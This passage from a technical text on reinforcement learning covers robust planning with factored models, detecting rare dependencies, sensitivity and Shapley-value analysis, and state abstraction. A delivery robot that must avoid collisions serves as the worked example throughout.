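The factored form makes planning harder because the joint probabilities are products of uncertain numbers. Suppose one variable becomes true with probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and another, independently, with probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The simplest method calculates a separate range for each joint outcome, which allows both to become true with probability 0.18 while only the first becomes true with probability 0.14. But $pq = 0.18$ requires $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, so the probability that only the first becomes true would be $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Including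 such impossible combinations makes the planner too pessimistic.

The researchers' preferred solution uses a technique called the McCormick relaxation. It replaces the product $pq$ with a new variable $h$ and limits $h$ by four linear inequalities. For example, $p$ and $q$ are never below their lower bounds $\underline p$ and $\underline q$, so $(p - \underline p)(q - \underline q) \ge 0$, which gives

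$$h \ge p\,\underline q + q\,\underline p - \underline p\,\underline q.$$

A standard solver can handle these inequalities quickly. In an aircraft problem with about 11,000 states, the exact method guaranteed a 0.73 probability of crossing the airspace without a collision and took 42 minutes. The relaxation gave the same value in 44 seconds. Using separate ranges took 6 seconds but guaranteed only 0.65.

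In the learning experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues gave a flat learner a million simulated runs and recorded the performance it could guarantee with 99.99% confidence. They then counted how many runs the factored learners needed to match it.

| Problem | Flat | Factored, separate ranges | Factored, McCormick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Two agents on a frozen lake | 1,000,000 | 36,000 | 16,000 |
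| Stock trading | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 70,000 |
| Computer network | 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 13,000 |
| Two delivery drones | 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 1,300 |

With the best method, using the factored form saved between 93% and 99.9% of the runs. Some of the guarantees the learners had to match were weak, though, such as a probability of only 0.07 of reaching the target safely for the drones. The problems also suit the method well. The two aircraft, for example, move independently until they collide. The researchers supplied all the dependencies, so the results do not show how the method would perform with a graph learned from data.

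### How a learner misses a rare dependency

The delivery robot meets a wet floor and a person together with probability 0.0002 per run. The probability that 1,000 random runs include this combination at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{1000} \approx 0.18.$$

In the other 82% of such datasets, the combination never occurs, so there are no collisions. A model without arrows from floor or person to collision fits these data perfectly. No test could detect the arrows, because a robot that never collides would be just as likely to produce the same records. Even one collision would not be enough to identify which of the four variables were responsible.

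If the model had both missing arrows, the robot could wait when the floor is wet and a person is there, and go otherwise. It would then never collide, and would deliver with probability 0.87999, slightly better than if it always went. Without the arrows, the model gives the robot no reason to treat those runs differently, so it can avoid collisions only by always waiting, which lowers the delivery probability to 0.83.

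More data would eventually include the combination, but causal dynamics learning could still miss it. Suppose the robot always goes, and the learner has unlimited data. Knowing whether a person is present helps to predict a collision only when the floor is wet, which happens in 1% of runs. In those runs, the collision probability is 0.5 with a person and zero without, or 0.01 on average. Let $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, a measure of how uncertain a yes/no outcome is. The conditional mutual information for the arrow from person to collision is then

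$$0.01 \times \big[H(0.01) - 0.02\,H(0.5)\big] \approx 0.0004.$$

The same calculation for the floor gives about 0.0005. In their 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained with thresholds of 0.01 to 0.02, at least twenty times higher. The arrow from battery to delivery, at about 0.07, would easily pass. A lower threshold would admit the collision arrows, but with limited data it would also admit more spurious ones. The test averages over all runs, so a strong effect in a very rare situation gets a low score.

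A dependency can be hard to detect when a feature rarely takes a certain value, even if that value's effect is not limited to a particular combination of other values. Guo and Brunskill describe a model with five yes/no features, in which the fifth changes how easily the others switch on. The fifth feature switches on only when its parents have one particular combination of values. An agent that has not yet learned to produce that combination almost always finds the fifth feature off, so it cannot discover that the feature influences anything. FS-EE therefore restores the features it has dropped whenever it raises $K$.

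### Directed exploration and expert knowledge

One remedy is to seek out rare situations on purpose. If the experimenters independently made the floor wet in half of the runs and put a person in the corridor in half, the conditional mutual information for each collision arrow would rise to about 0.11, well above the thresholds. But if the robot always went, about 125 in 1,000 runs would end in a collision, compared with an average of 0.1 in ordinary use. Nobody would do this with real people, but a dummy or a simulation would avoid the injuries. However, the danger would appear in a simulation only if its designers had included the effect of wet floors on braking, in which case they already knew about the dependency.

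The experimenters would also have to know which combinations to set up. With twenty yes/no variables, there are 760 ways to fix the values of two of them and 77,520 ways to fix the values of four. One run covers many of these combinations at once, but a systematic search still gets much longer as more variables are fixed together.

An agent can choose its own experiments only if its actions can bring about the situations it wants to test. FS-EE assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable expected time. The delivery robot cannot wet the floor or summon a person, so it would have to wait for a wet floor and a person to occur together by chance, which takes 5,000 runs on average.

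In the 2022 robot-arm experiments, Wang and colleagues tested a form of directed exploration. They rewarded the agent for reaching states where a model with all the arrows predicted better than one with only the arrows found so far, which suggests that an arrow is missing. This agent found 61.2% of the real arrows, compared with 59.3% for an agent that chose its movements at random. The difference is not clear evidence of an improvement, because each method had three training runs and the standard deviation for random choice was 4.2 points. An agent rewarded only for prediction errors found 57.3%. It kept moving the movable cube, whose motion was hard to predict, and neglected the obstacles.

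The other remedy is to ask an expert which arrows to draw. People who know the building could say that wet floors and pedestrians matter for collisions without knowing any probabilities. The method of Schnitzer and colleagues can use such knowledge. If a combination of parent values never occurs in the data, every probability in that row of the table may lie anywhere between zero and one. A planner that minimises the worst-case chance of a collision would therefore allow for the possibility that "go" is certain to cause one when the floor is wet and a person is present.

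This alone would not make the robot wait, because the data contain no examples of waiting in that situation either. The expert also has to say that floor and person do not affect collisions when the robot waits. The program can then estimate the collision probability from every run in which the robot waited. After 500 such runs without a collision, the upper end of a 95% interval for that probability is about 0.007, so the planner chooses waiting over going. The robot would make the right choice in a situation it had never encountered, but only because the expert was right about which arrows to include and leave out.

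Asking experts to include every arrow they can think of is safer than relying on them to be selective, but it makes the tables much larger. If the collision variable has ten possible yes/no hazards as parents, its table has to cover 1,024 combinations, most of which may never appear in the data. A worst-case planner would treat "go" as dangerous in every unseen combination, so the robot would often wait unnecessarily.

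## Measuring how much each variable changes the chance of success

To rank influences by size, a modeller can vary either a variable's value or a probability in the model's tables. Varying a value shows, for example, how much the goal probability falls when the battery is low instead of high, which helps the modeller choose variables for a smaller model. The modeller can find out which table entries need to be accurate by varying the probabilities, for example by calculating how much the goal probability falls if 21% of runs start with a low battery instead of 20%.

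### Changing a transition probability

A fixed policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which moves from state to state at random without any decisions. Set aside the goal states, the unsafe states and any other states from which the chain cannot reach the goal. For the states that remain, let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities among them, and let $b_s$ be the probability of entering the goal directly from state $s$. Write $x_s$ for the goal probability from $s$. A run from $s$ succeeds either by entering the goal at the next step or by moving to another remaining state and succeeding from there, so

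$$x = b + Px, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = (I - P)^{-1} b,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because every remaining state has some chance of reaching the goal, so the chain cannot stay among these states forever.

Now suppose that some of the probabilities depend on a parameter, and let a prime mark the derivative with respect to it. The product rule gives $x' = P'x + Px' + b'$, and solving for $x'$ gives

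$$x' = (I - P)^{-1}\,(P'x + b').$$

The formula assumes that a small change in the parameter neither creates nor removes a transition.

Take a gripper that tries to pick up a parcel. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, leaves the gripper free to retry with probability 0.3, and fails for good with probability 0.1. There is one remaining state, with $P = 0.3$ and $b = 0.6$, so

$$x = \frac{0.6}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.857.$$

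If the retry probability rises and the failure probability falls by the same amount, then $P' = 1$ and $b' = 0$, and the derivative is $0.857/0.7 \approx 1.22$. Raising the retry probability from 0.30 to 0.31 should add about 0.0122 to the goal probability. The exact gain is 0.0124, because the derivative grows slightly as the retry probability rises.

The derivative depends on which other probabilities fall when the retry probability rises. If only the success probability falls, then $b' = -1$ and the derivative is $(0.857 - 1)/0.7 \approx -0.20$. If the success and failure probabilities both fall, in a ratio of six to one, the derivative is exactly zero. So a modeller has to specify how the other probabilities change before calculating how sensitive the chance of reaching the goal is to one of them.

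The inverse matrix equals $I + P + P^2 + \dots$, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state. The derivative is therefore the expected number of visits to the affected states multiplied by the effect of the change on each visit. The gripper makes $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts on average, and an extra chance to retry is worth 0.857 each time.

A parameter that applies only in rarely visited states therefore has a small derivative, however much it matters in those states. Suppose the delivery robot always goes. Its goal probability has a derivative of about 0.8 with respect to the 0.95 chance of delivering on a high battery, because 80% of runs start with a high battery. The derivative with respect to the 0.5 chance of a collision on a wet floor with a person present is $-0.88 \times 0.0002 = -0.000176$, about 4,500 times smaller in magnitude.

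### Models with thousands of parameters

*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of derivative to large models. It uses expected total reward, for which the $b'$ term is zero if the rewards do not depend on the parameter. The goal probability is also an expected total reward if each state gives a reward of $b_s$, but the $b'$ term must then be included.

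The researchers' running example is a vehicle that carries a package to a warehouse over five types of terrain. The vehicle may slip, and they estimate the probability of slipping on each type from samples. The trip takes 25.51 steps on average with these estimates and 21.62 with the true probabilities. To decide where to collect more data, they calculate two derivatives. The first measures how the expected number of steps changes with each slipping probability. The second measures how an upper bound on the number of steps changes with one more sample, which narrows the interval around the estimated probability.

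| Terrain | Samples so far | Derivative in slipping probability | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the largest effect on the trip, but the vehicle already has 60 samples from it. Another sample from terrain 1 tightens the bound about forty times as much as another from terrain 4. Terrain 3 has no effect because the route never crosses it.

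Calculating every derivative this way means solving one system of equations for the expected reward and another for each parameter. Often only the largest few matter, so Badings and colleagues find those with a single optimisation problem. They give each parameter $i$ a switch $z_i$ and solve

$$\max_{y,\,z}\; \sigma^{\top} y \quad \text{subject to} \quad (I-P)\,y = \sum_i z_i\, P_i'\,x, \qquad \sum_i z_i = k, \qquad 0 \le z_i \le 1,$$

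where $\sigma$ is the distribution of starting states and $P_i'$ is the derivative of $P$ with respect to parameter $i$. The objective adds up the derivatives whose switches are on, so the best choice turns on the $k$ largest. Allowing fractional switches makes this a linear program, which a solver can handle quickly, and the researchers prove that it always has an optimal solution with every switch fully on or off.

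On a grid with 80,000 states and 1,000 parameters, calculating the expected reward took 26 seconds and finding the largest derivative took 49 seconds. The researchers timed ten derivatives and estimated that calculating all 1,000 would take about ten minutes. With 1.28 million states, calculating the reward took 15 minutes and finding the largest derivative took 26 minutes, while calculating every derivative would take an estimated ten hours. With the same number of states and 10,000 parameters, calculating the reward alone exceeded the one-hour limit.

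Computing the full list of derivatives can take less work than the comparison suggests. Solving $w^{\top} = \sigma^{\top}(I-P)^{-1}$ once gives the expected number of visits to every state from the start. Each derivative is then the product $w^{\top}(P_i'x + b_i')$, so all the derivatives together require solving only two systems of equations, one for $x$ and one for $w$, however many parameters there are.

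The method also works for models with intervals instead of exact probabilities. For these models, calculating the worst-case reward is the slow step. On a grid with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, it took almost six minutes, and finding the largest derivative then took under four seconds. The derivative does not always exist for these models, because a tiny change in an interval can make the worst case jump from one set of probabilities to another.

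In two learning experiments, one with 100 terrain types and one with a drone model of 1,053 parameters, Badings and colleagues used the derivatives to choose which parameter to sample next. Their estimates approached the true value faster than when they sampled evenly or sampled the parameter with the widest interval. The gain is specific to the chosen output. A program that chose parameters to sample by their effect on the delivery robot's goal probability would give low priority to the chance of a collision, whose derivative is only −0.000176.

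### Changing a variable's value

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a run starting with the values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ reaches the goal under a fixed policy. For the delivery robot that always goes, $f$ is 0.95 when the battery is high and 0.60 when it is low. Both probabilities halve if the floor is wet and a person is present.

The simplest method changes one variable at a time from a chosen nominal state, such as a high battery, a dry floor and an empty corridor. From this state, switching to a low battery lowers the delivery probability by 0.35. Wetting the floor has no effect on it because nobody is there to collide with, and adding a person has no effect because the floor is dry. The method needs only one extra calculation for each yes/no variable, but the results hold only if the other variables keep their nominal values. If a person were already in the corridor, wetting the floor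 would lower the delivery probability by 0.475.

Averaging over the other variables removes the dependence on a nominal state. The difference of conditional means for variable $i$ is

$$E[f(X) \mid X_i = 1] - E[f(X) \mid X_i = 0],$$

where $X$ is a random start. On a wet floor there is a person in 2% of runs, so the average delivery probability is $0.88 \times (1 - 0.02 \times 0.5) = 0.8712$, against 0.88 on a dry one. The floor's effect is therefore −0.0088. The same calculation gives −0.0044 for the person and just under −0.35 for a low battery.

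For a yes/no variable drawn independently at the start, this difference is also the derivative of the overall goal probability with respect to the chance of drawing a one. If 21% instead of 20% of runs started with a low battery, the robot's goal probability would fall by about 0.0035.

The difference measures a variable's own effect only if the variable is independent of the others. Suppose the depot gave red parcels to robots with low batteries and blue parcels to the rest. The average delivery probability would then be 0.35 lower for red parcels than for blue ones, even though colour has no effect.

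#### Shares of the variance

Neither measure works well for a variable with many values, such as the robot's location, because it compares only two values at a time. Variance-based indices, also called Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid this by asking how much of the variation in $f$ a variable accounts for. The first-order index of variable $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))}.$$

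The conditional means of $f$ given the battery are 0.949905 and 0.59994, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Their variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.349965^2 \approx 0.019596$. The total variance of $f$ is about 0.019636, so the battery explains 99.8% of it. On their own, the floor explains 0.004% and the person 0.002%.

Almost all of the remaining 0.2% comes from the floor and the person acting together. A first-order index leaves this out, but a total-effect index includes it. With $X_{-i}$ for all the variables except $i$, the total-effect index is

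$$T_i = \frac{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(X))},$$

the share of the variance that remains, on average, once every other variable is known. It is 0.20% for the floor and 0.20% for the person. The two add up to more than their real contribution because each index counts the shared part in full.

The shares from variance-based indices add up properly only if the variables are independent. They also depend on the distribution of starting states, so that distribution has to be right. If the floor were wet in half of all runs and a person were present in half, the battery's first-order share would drop from 99.8% to 29%, although a low battery would do the same damage as before.

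The 99.8% is the battery's share of the variance in the delivery probability, which depends only on the starting values. Whether a particular run delivers also depends on luck, since a robot with a high battery still fails one time in twenty. The battery therefore explains only about 18.5% of the variance in that yes/no result.

#### Shapley values

When two variables jointly produce an effect, a method has to divide it between them. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, do this for players who earn something together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third party has two. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can do so alone, so all three get a Shapley value of one third.

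To apply the idea to variables, let $v(C)$ be the expected goal probability when only the variables in the set $C$ are known, so that $v(C) = E[f(X) \mid X_C = x_C]$. The Shapley value of variable $i$ in the state $x$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $n$ variables. This is the average change in $v$ when variable $i$ becomes known, over all the orders in which someone could learn the variables one by one.

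Shapley values are the only division that satisfies these four axioms. The values must add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Two variables that always contribute equally must get equal values. A variable that never contributes must get zero. The values for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of the values for each game.

A run with a high battery, a wet floor and a person present has a delivery probability of 0.475, compared with 0.880 for a run about which nothing is known. The Shapley values divide this difference of −0.405 into +0.058 for the battery, −0.234 for the floor and −0.229 for the person. Learning about the floor before the person lowers the expected delivery probability by only about 0.009. Learning about it after the person lowers the probability by 0.44 or 0.47, depending on whether the battery level is already known.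 The floor's Shapley value averages these cases.

In an ordinary run, with a high battery, a dry floor and nobody nearby, the battery has a value of 0.070 and the two hazards have values of less than 0.0001 each. Averaging these values over all runs does not give a useful ranking. A high battery contributes about +0.07 in 80% of runs and a low one about −0.28 in the other 20%, so the battery's average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is always zero when the baseline is the average over the states the agent visits.

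An analyst can get one figure per variable across all runs by applying the Shapley formula to the variance instead, with $v(C) = \operatorname{Var}(E[f(X) \mid X_C])$. This splits each shared effect evenly among the variables involved. The table shows the results for the policy that always goes.

| Measure | Low battery | Wet floor | Person | Parcel colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change from the nominal state | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
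| Difference of conditional means | −0.35 | −0.0088 | −0.0044 | 0 |
| First-order share of variance | 99.8% | 0.004% | 0.002% | 0 |
| Total-effect share of variance | 99.8% | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0 |
| Shapley share of variance | 99.8% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 |

For the variance shares, each column heading refers to a whole variable rather than one of its values. With a 1% cut-off, every variance measure would keep the battery and drop the other variables. The one-at-a-time measure does not distinguish the floor and the person from the colour of the parcel. Only the Shapley values for the dangerous state rank the two hazards highest, and an analyst would have to know about that state already to check it.

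When variables are correlated, Shapley values depend on how the unknown variables are drawn. The definition above draws them from their distribution conditional on the known ones. If red parcels went only to robots with low batteries, the colour would reveal the battery level, and the two would share the credit equally. Drawing the unknown values without regard to the known ones would give the colour zero credit, but the calculation would include starts that never occur, such as a red parcel on a robot with a high battery. Beechey and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional version, but note that the choice may depend on the user.

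### Letting the policy adapt

All of these figures assume that the robot always goes. If it instead waits whenever the floor is wet and a person is there, its goal probability rises to 0.87999. On a high battery, a wet floor and a person together would then lower the delivery probability from 0.95 to 0.90 instead of to 0.475. The floor's difference of conditional means would shrink from −0.0088 to −0.001.

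A policy that responds well to a hazard makes the hazard look less important. An analyst who measured the careful robot might conclude that the floor hardly matters and remove it from the model. The robot's policy would then lose the information that kept the floor's effect small.

A better question for choosing variables is what the robot would lose by not seeing them. Let $V(C)$ be the highest goal probability that any policy can achieve if it sees only the variables in $C$. The value of observing a group of variables $D$ is

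$$V(F) - V(F \setminus D).$$

Each term in the subtraction uses its own best policy. When the delivery robot cannot see both the floor and the person, its best policy is to go every time, since going delivers with probability 0.879912 and waiting with 0.83. The loss is $0.87999 - 0.879912 = 0.000078$. This equals $0.0002 \times (0.83 - 0.44)$, because the dangerous combination occurs with probability 0.0002 and waiting there raises the probability of delivery from 0.44 to 0.83.

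| Robot cannot see | Best policy | Goal probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| parcel colour | wait if wet and occupied, otherwise go | 0.879990 | 0 |
| battery | wait if wet and occupied, otherwise go | 0.879990 | 0 |
| floor | always go | 0.879912 | 0.000078 |
| person | always go | 0.879912 | 0.000078 |
| floor and person | always go | 0.879912 | 0.000078 |

This reverses the earlier ranking. The battery explains nearly all the variation in delivery, but it never changes which action is best, so the robot gains nothing by observing it. The floor and the person do change the best action, but observing them adds only 78 deliveries in a million runs, so a numerical cut-off would probably remove them here too.

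Hiding whether the floor is dry lowers the robot's chance of success by 0.000078, and so does hiding whether a person is present. Hiding both lowers it by no more than hiding either one, because observing the person doesn't help a robot that can't observe the floor. Even when a person is present, the floor is dry 99% of the time, so that robot does best to go anyway. Someone who removes variables one by one therefore has to recalculate the losses after each removal.

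The value of observing is much harder to calculate in a problem with many decisions than in this example. When part of the state is hidden, a policy may need to use earlier events to estimate it, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. Planning researchers therefore usually calculate a bound on the loss from using a smaller model, rather than the exact loss.

Letting the policy adapt also affects sensitivity to probabilities, but only after a large enough change. If one policy is clearly the best, it remains the best when a probability moves slightly, and the formula for a fixed policy still gives the right derivative. For example, a robot that sees the person but not the floor should always go as long as the floor is wet in less than about 11.4% of runs. In that range, the derivative of its goal probability with respect to the share of wet runs is −0.0088. Above 11.4%, the robot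 should wait whenever a person is present. Its goal probability then no longer depends on the floor, so the derivative becomes zero. The derivative at the current value of 1% does not show this switch. Badings and colleagues avoid the issue by analysing only models without decisions and leave models with decisions to future work.

### Explaining a trained agent

Reinforcement learning researchers face the same choice between a fixed and a re-optimised policy when they try to explain an agent that has already learned to act. Beechey and colleagues considered training a new policy for each set of visible features. They rejected this because such training may not converge when features are missing, and because the new policy might have little to do with the agent they wanted to explain. They keep the original policy instead. When some features are hidden, the agent picks each action with the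 average probability that the original policy gives it across the states that match the visible features:

$$\mu(a \mid s_C) = E\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\big],$$

where the average weights each state by how often the original agent visits it.

They then calculate three kinds of Shapley value. Behaviour values explain the probability of an action. Outcome values explain the return the agent actually collects, by letting it act on partial information in one state and normally everywhere else. Prediction values explain an observer's forecast of the return, without changing what the agent does. The delivery robot measures in the previous sections are all of the prediction kind, because they track how the forecast depends on the variables' starting values while the policy stays the same.

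Behaviour, outcome and prediction values can disagree completely. A robot that always goes uses no features, so hiding them changes neither its actions nor its results. Its behaviour and outcome values are therefore zero for every variable, including the battery, but its prediction values in an ordinary state still attribute nearly all the credit to the battery. The same researchers' earlier *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) warns that Shapley values for a value function, which forecasts the return from each state, do not explain an agent's performance. Several earlier studies had applied Shapley values to such forecasts.

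Noughts and crosses shows the opposite case. Beechey and colleagues studied a position in which an agent loses unless it blocks a line. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and all the prediction values are zero. The outcome values are highest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent has to see in order to block.

The careful delivery robot, which waits when the floor is wet and a person is there, gives a similar result. In that state with a high battery, its outcome values are about 0.215 for the floor, 0.210 for the person and zero for the battery. With every feature hidden, the robot would go with probability 0.9998, its average rate, and its chance of delivering would fall from 0.90 to 0.475. Outcome values thus identify the relevant variables when calculated for the right state.

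Averaged over all runs, hiding every feature in this way lowers the careful robot's goal probability by 0.000088, slightly more than the 0.000078 drop with a re-optimised policy. The drop is larger because the imitation waits at random in one run in 5,000, which almost never helps, while a re-optimised robot would always go.

### Estimates from data and learned models

The calculations so far have used the true probabilities. If an analyst has only records of runs, small effects are hard to distinguish from chance. For the robot that always goes, about 40 runs are enough for the battery's difference of conditional means to reach two standard errors. The floor's difference takes almost 600,000 runs, because it is forty times smaller and only one run in a hundred has a wet floor. The person's difference takes more than a million.

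A learned model can make better use of the data by combining information from many runs. One popular way to measure a feature's importance in such a model is to randomly shuffle its recorded values among the runs and see how much worse the predictions become. If the variables are independent and the model is perfect, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by twice the variance in the numerator of its total-effect index. Shuffling the robot's battery readings would raise the error by 0.039, and shuffling the floor readings would raise it about 1/500 as much.

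Shuffling a variable that is correlated with others creates combinations absent from the training data, and the model's predictions for them may be worthless. The measure also shows how much the model relies on a variable, which can differ from how much the variable affects the actual chance of success. If the training data lack the combination of a wet floor and a person, as 82% of datasets with 1,000 runs do, shuffling either variable would probably make little difference.

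Xu and Chen (2021), in *A Validation Tool for Designing Reinforcement Learning Environments*, built a related test of whether a set of features suits a reinforcement learning problem. They trained ten neural networks to predict the next state and the reward. To test whether a feature helps predict the reward, they replaced its values with their average and measured the increase in error. To test whether the agent can influence a feature, they shuffled the actions and measured the change in the predicted next state. In seven artificial environments with ten features each, the results matched what they expected from the design.

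One of those environments contained a hidden factor that drove both the features and the reward. The tool correctly flagged the features as useful for predicting the reward, but changing them would not have changed the reward. Xu and Chen list this as a limitation. In a second paper, *A Feature Analysis Tool for Batch RL Datasets* (2021), they tried the method on a simulated two-legged walker. The features and actions had little measurable effect on the predictions, which they attribute partly to the data, because a walker that moves at random rarely does anything informative.

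The tool's statistical rule can also miss rare effects. Xu and Chen count a feature as relevant only if at least three quarters of their measurements, taken on small batches of data, are above zero. They acknowledge that this is too strict for a feature that responds to actions in only 10% of states. The rule would work even less well for the delivery robot's floor, because more than half of the batches of 64 runs would contain no wet floor. In those batches, replacing the floor's value with the batch average would change nothing, so the floor would fail the test however dangerous it was.

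Exact Shapley values require much more computation than either of these tests, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues describe a version of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states as close to the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact sum with estimates from neural networks. One network is trained to estimate what the agent would do, or how much reward it would collect, with any given set of features visible. Another is trained to output the Shapley values of all features at once for any state, so explaining a new state takes a single pass through that network.

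Beechey and Şimşek tested this on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for every network they tested. In larger versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last of which has at least 280 billion states, the networks settled after roughly the same amount of training. Nobody could check the networks' accuracy in these larger versions, since exact values for 36 features would involve about 69 billion feature sets per state. Beechey and Şimşek note that a low training error at this scale shows only that the second network reproduces the first one's estimates, which may be wrong.

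The first network can also be left out when explaining behaviour. Each time training the second network requires an estimate for a set of visible features, the program picks one random state that matches those features and uses the agent's action probability there. Individual estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. In the small game, this method halved total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

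The accuracy figures don't rule out errors that matter to a safety analyst. A mean squared error of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.1, more than ten times the floor's average effect on delivery. Training also weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The delivery robot starts in the dangerous combination in 0.02% of runs, so valuing the floor at zero there instead of −0.234 would raise the network's mean squared error for that feature by only about 0.00001.

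## State abstraction: which states may be treated as one

Building a smaller model from a ranking of variables requires deciding which states to treat as one and working out how much performance the policy loses as a result. A state abstraction $\phi$ maps every state to a group, and each group becomes one state of the smaller, abstract model. A policy for that model picks one action per group, and the robot takes that action in every state of the group.

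The simplest abstraction drops a variable, which merges all states that differ only in that variable. An abstraction can also merge some of a variable's values, such as neighbouring rooms in a building, or merge values only in certain situations. The delivery robot, for example, can start in 16 states, and dropping the parcel's colour leaves eight. The floor and the person matter only in combination, so their three harmless combinations can be merged. This leaves four groups, which differ in whether the battery is high or low and whether the dangerous combination is present. Dropping variables cannot produce these groups, because dropping the floor or the person merges the dangerous combination with harmless ones, while keeping both along with the battery leaves all eight states.

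### What merged states must have in common

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) presents a single framework for several conditions that researchers had proposed for merging states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* draws on that framework and reviews a hierarchy of five types of abstraction, from strict to loose.

The strictest condition is bisimulation, also called model-irrelevance. It requires merged states to have the same rewards and the same probability of moving to each group. AlwaysSafe's safety model meets this condition with costs in place of rewards. If the objective is the probability of reaching a goal state, merged states must be either all goal states or all non-goal states, instead of having the same rewards.

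The looser conditions compare values. Let $Q^*(s,a)$, the action value, be the best expected result that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the highest action value in that state. To see how the conditions differ, suppose a robot starts in one of five rooms and can take the corridor or the lift.

| Room | Corridor | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivers with probability 0.9 | delivers with probability 0.6 |
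| 2 | leads to a door, where either action delivers with probability 0.9 | delivers with probability 0.6 |
| 3 | leads to a junction, where the corridor delivers with probability 0.9 and the lift never does | delivers with probability 0.6 |
| 4 | delivers with probability 0.9 | delivers with probability 0.3 |
| 5 | delivers with probability 0.7 | delivers with probability 0.3 |

Each looser condition lets one more room join the first group:

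| Merged states must share | Resulting groups of rooms |
|---|---|
| chances of moving to each group (bisimulation) | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |
| the value of every action, whatever policy follows | {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5} |
| the value of every action, if the best policy follows | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5} |
| the best action and its value | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} |
| the best action only | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

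Room 3 differs from rooms 1 and 2 only under a policy that makes the wrong choice at the junction. Room 4 differs from them only in the value of an action that a good policy would never take there.

Under every condition except the loosest, a planner that solves the abstract model finds a policy that is optimal in the original. Merged states then share a best action and have the same value, so that action remains best after averaging over the group. The loosest condition doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose the robot is in a hall with two exits. One leads to room 1 but breaks the robot down 1% of the time, and the other always leads to room 5. The robot reaches the goal with probability $0.99 \times 0.9 = 0.891$ through the first exit and 0.7 through the second. But if the abstract model merges rooms 1 and 5, both exits lead to the same abstract state, and the planner chooses the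 second because it has no breakdowns.

The looser conditions are also less practical, because finding out which states share a best action or an optimal value usually requires solving the original problem first. David Abel writes in his thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that this defeats "the purpose of abstraction". A program can check bisimulation from the transition tables alone, but it may find few states to merge, as in the five rooms.

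Bisimulation works well for the delivery robot, reducing the 64 states of the model with a single outcome variable to six groups: the four starting groups, one for "delivered", and one for everything else. The last group contains both "collided" and "failed", because neither is a goal state and the robot never leaves either one. So if the objective is delivery alone, even the strictest condition merges a collision with a harmless breakdown. Requiring the states in each group to be either all safe or all unsafe adds a seventh group and separates the two.

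### Approximate abstraction and its loss bound

Few states match exactly, so a modeller may want to merge states that are merely similar. Abel, D. Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman studied this in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), and a chapter of Abel's thesis builds on that paper. The thesis proves that some approximate abstractions still allow near-optimal behaviour. The modeller can merge more or fewer states by changing how similar two states have to be.

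One version of the condition lets two states share a group if their action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The loss then depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one that makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. A bound follows in three steps:

1. Replacing a state's action values with an average over its group changes each of them by at most $\varepsilon$.
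2. The abstract model makes an error of this size at every later step too, with the usual discount, so its action values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The abstract model may overrate one action and underrate another, so the action it ranks highest can be worse than the best one by twice that error. The policy can lose this much at every step, again with a discount.

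The policy $\pi$ from the abstract model therefore satisfies, for every state $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The squared term makes the bound weak for long tasks. With rewards between zero and one and $\gamma = 0.95$, the return is at most 20. According to the bound, merging states whose action values differ by 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same difference gives a bound of 200, which is twice the largest possible return and therefore too large to be informative.

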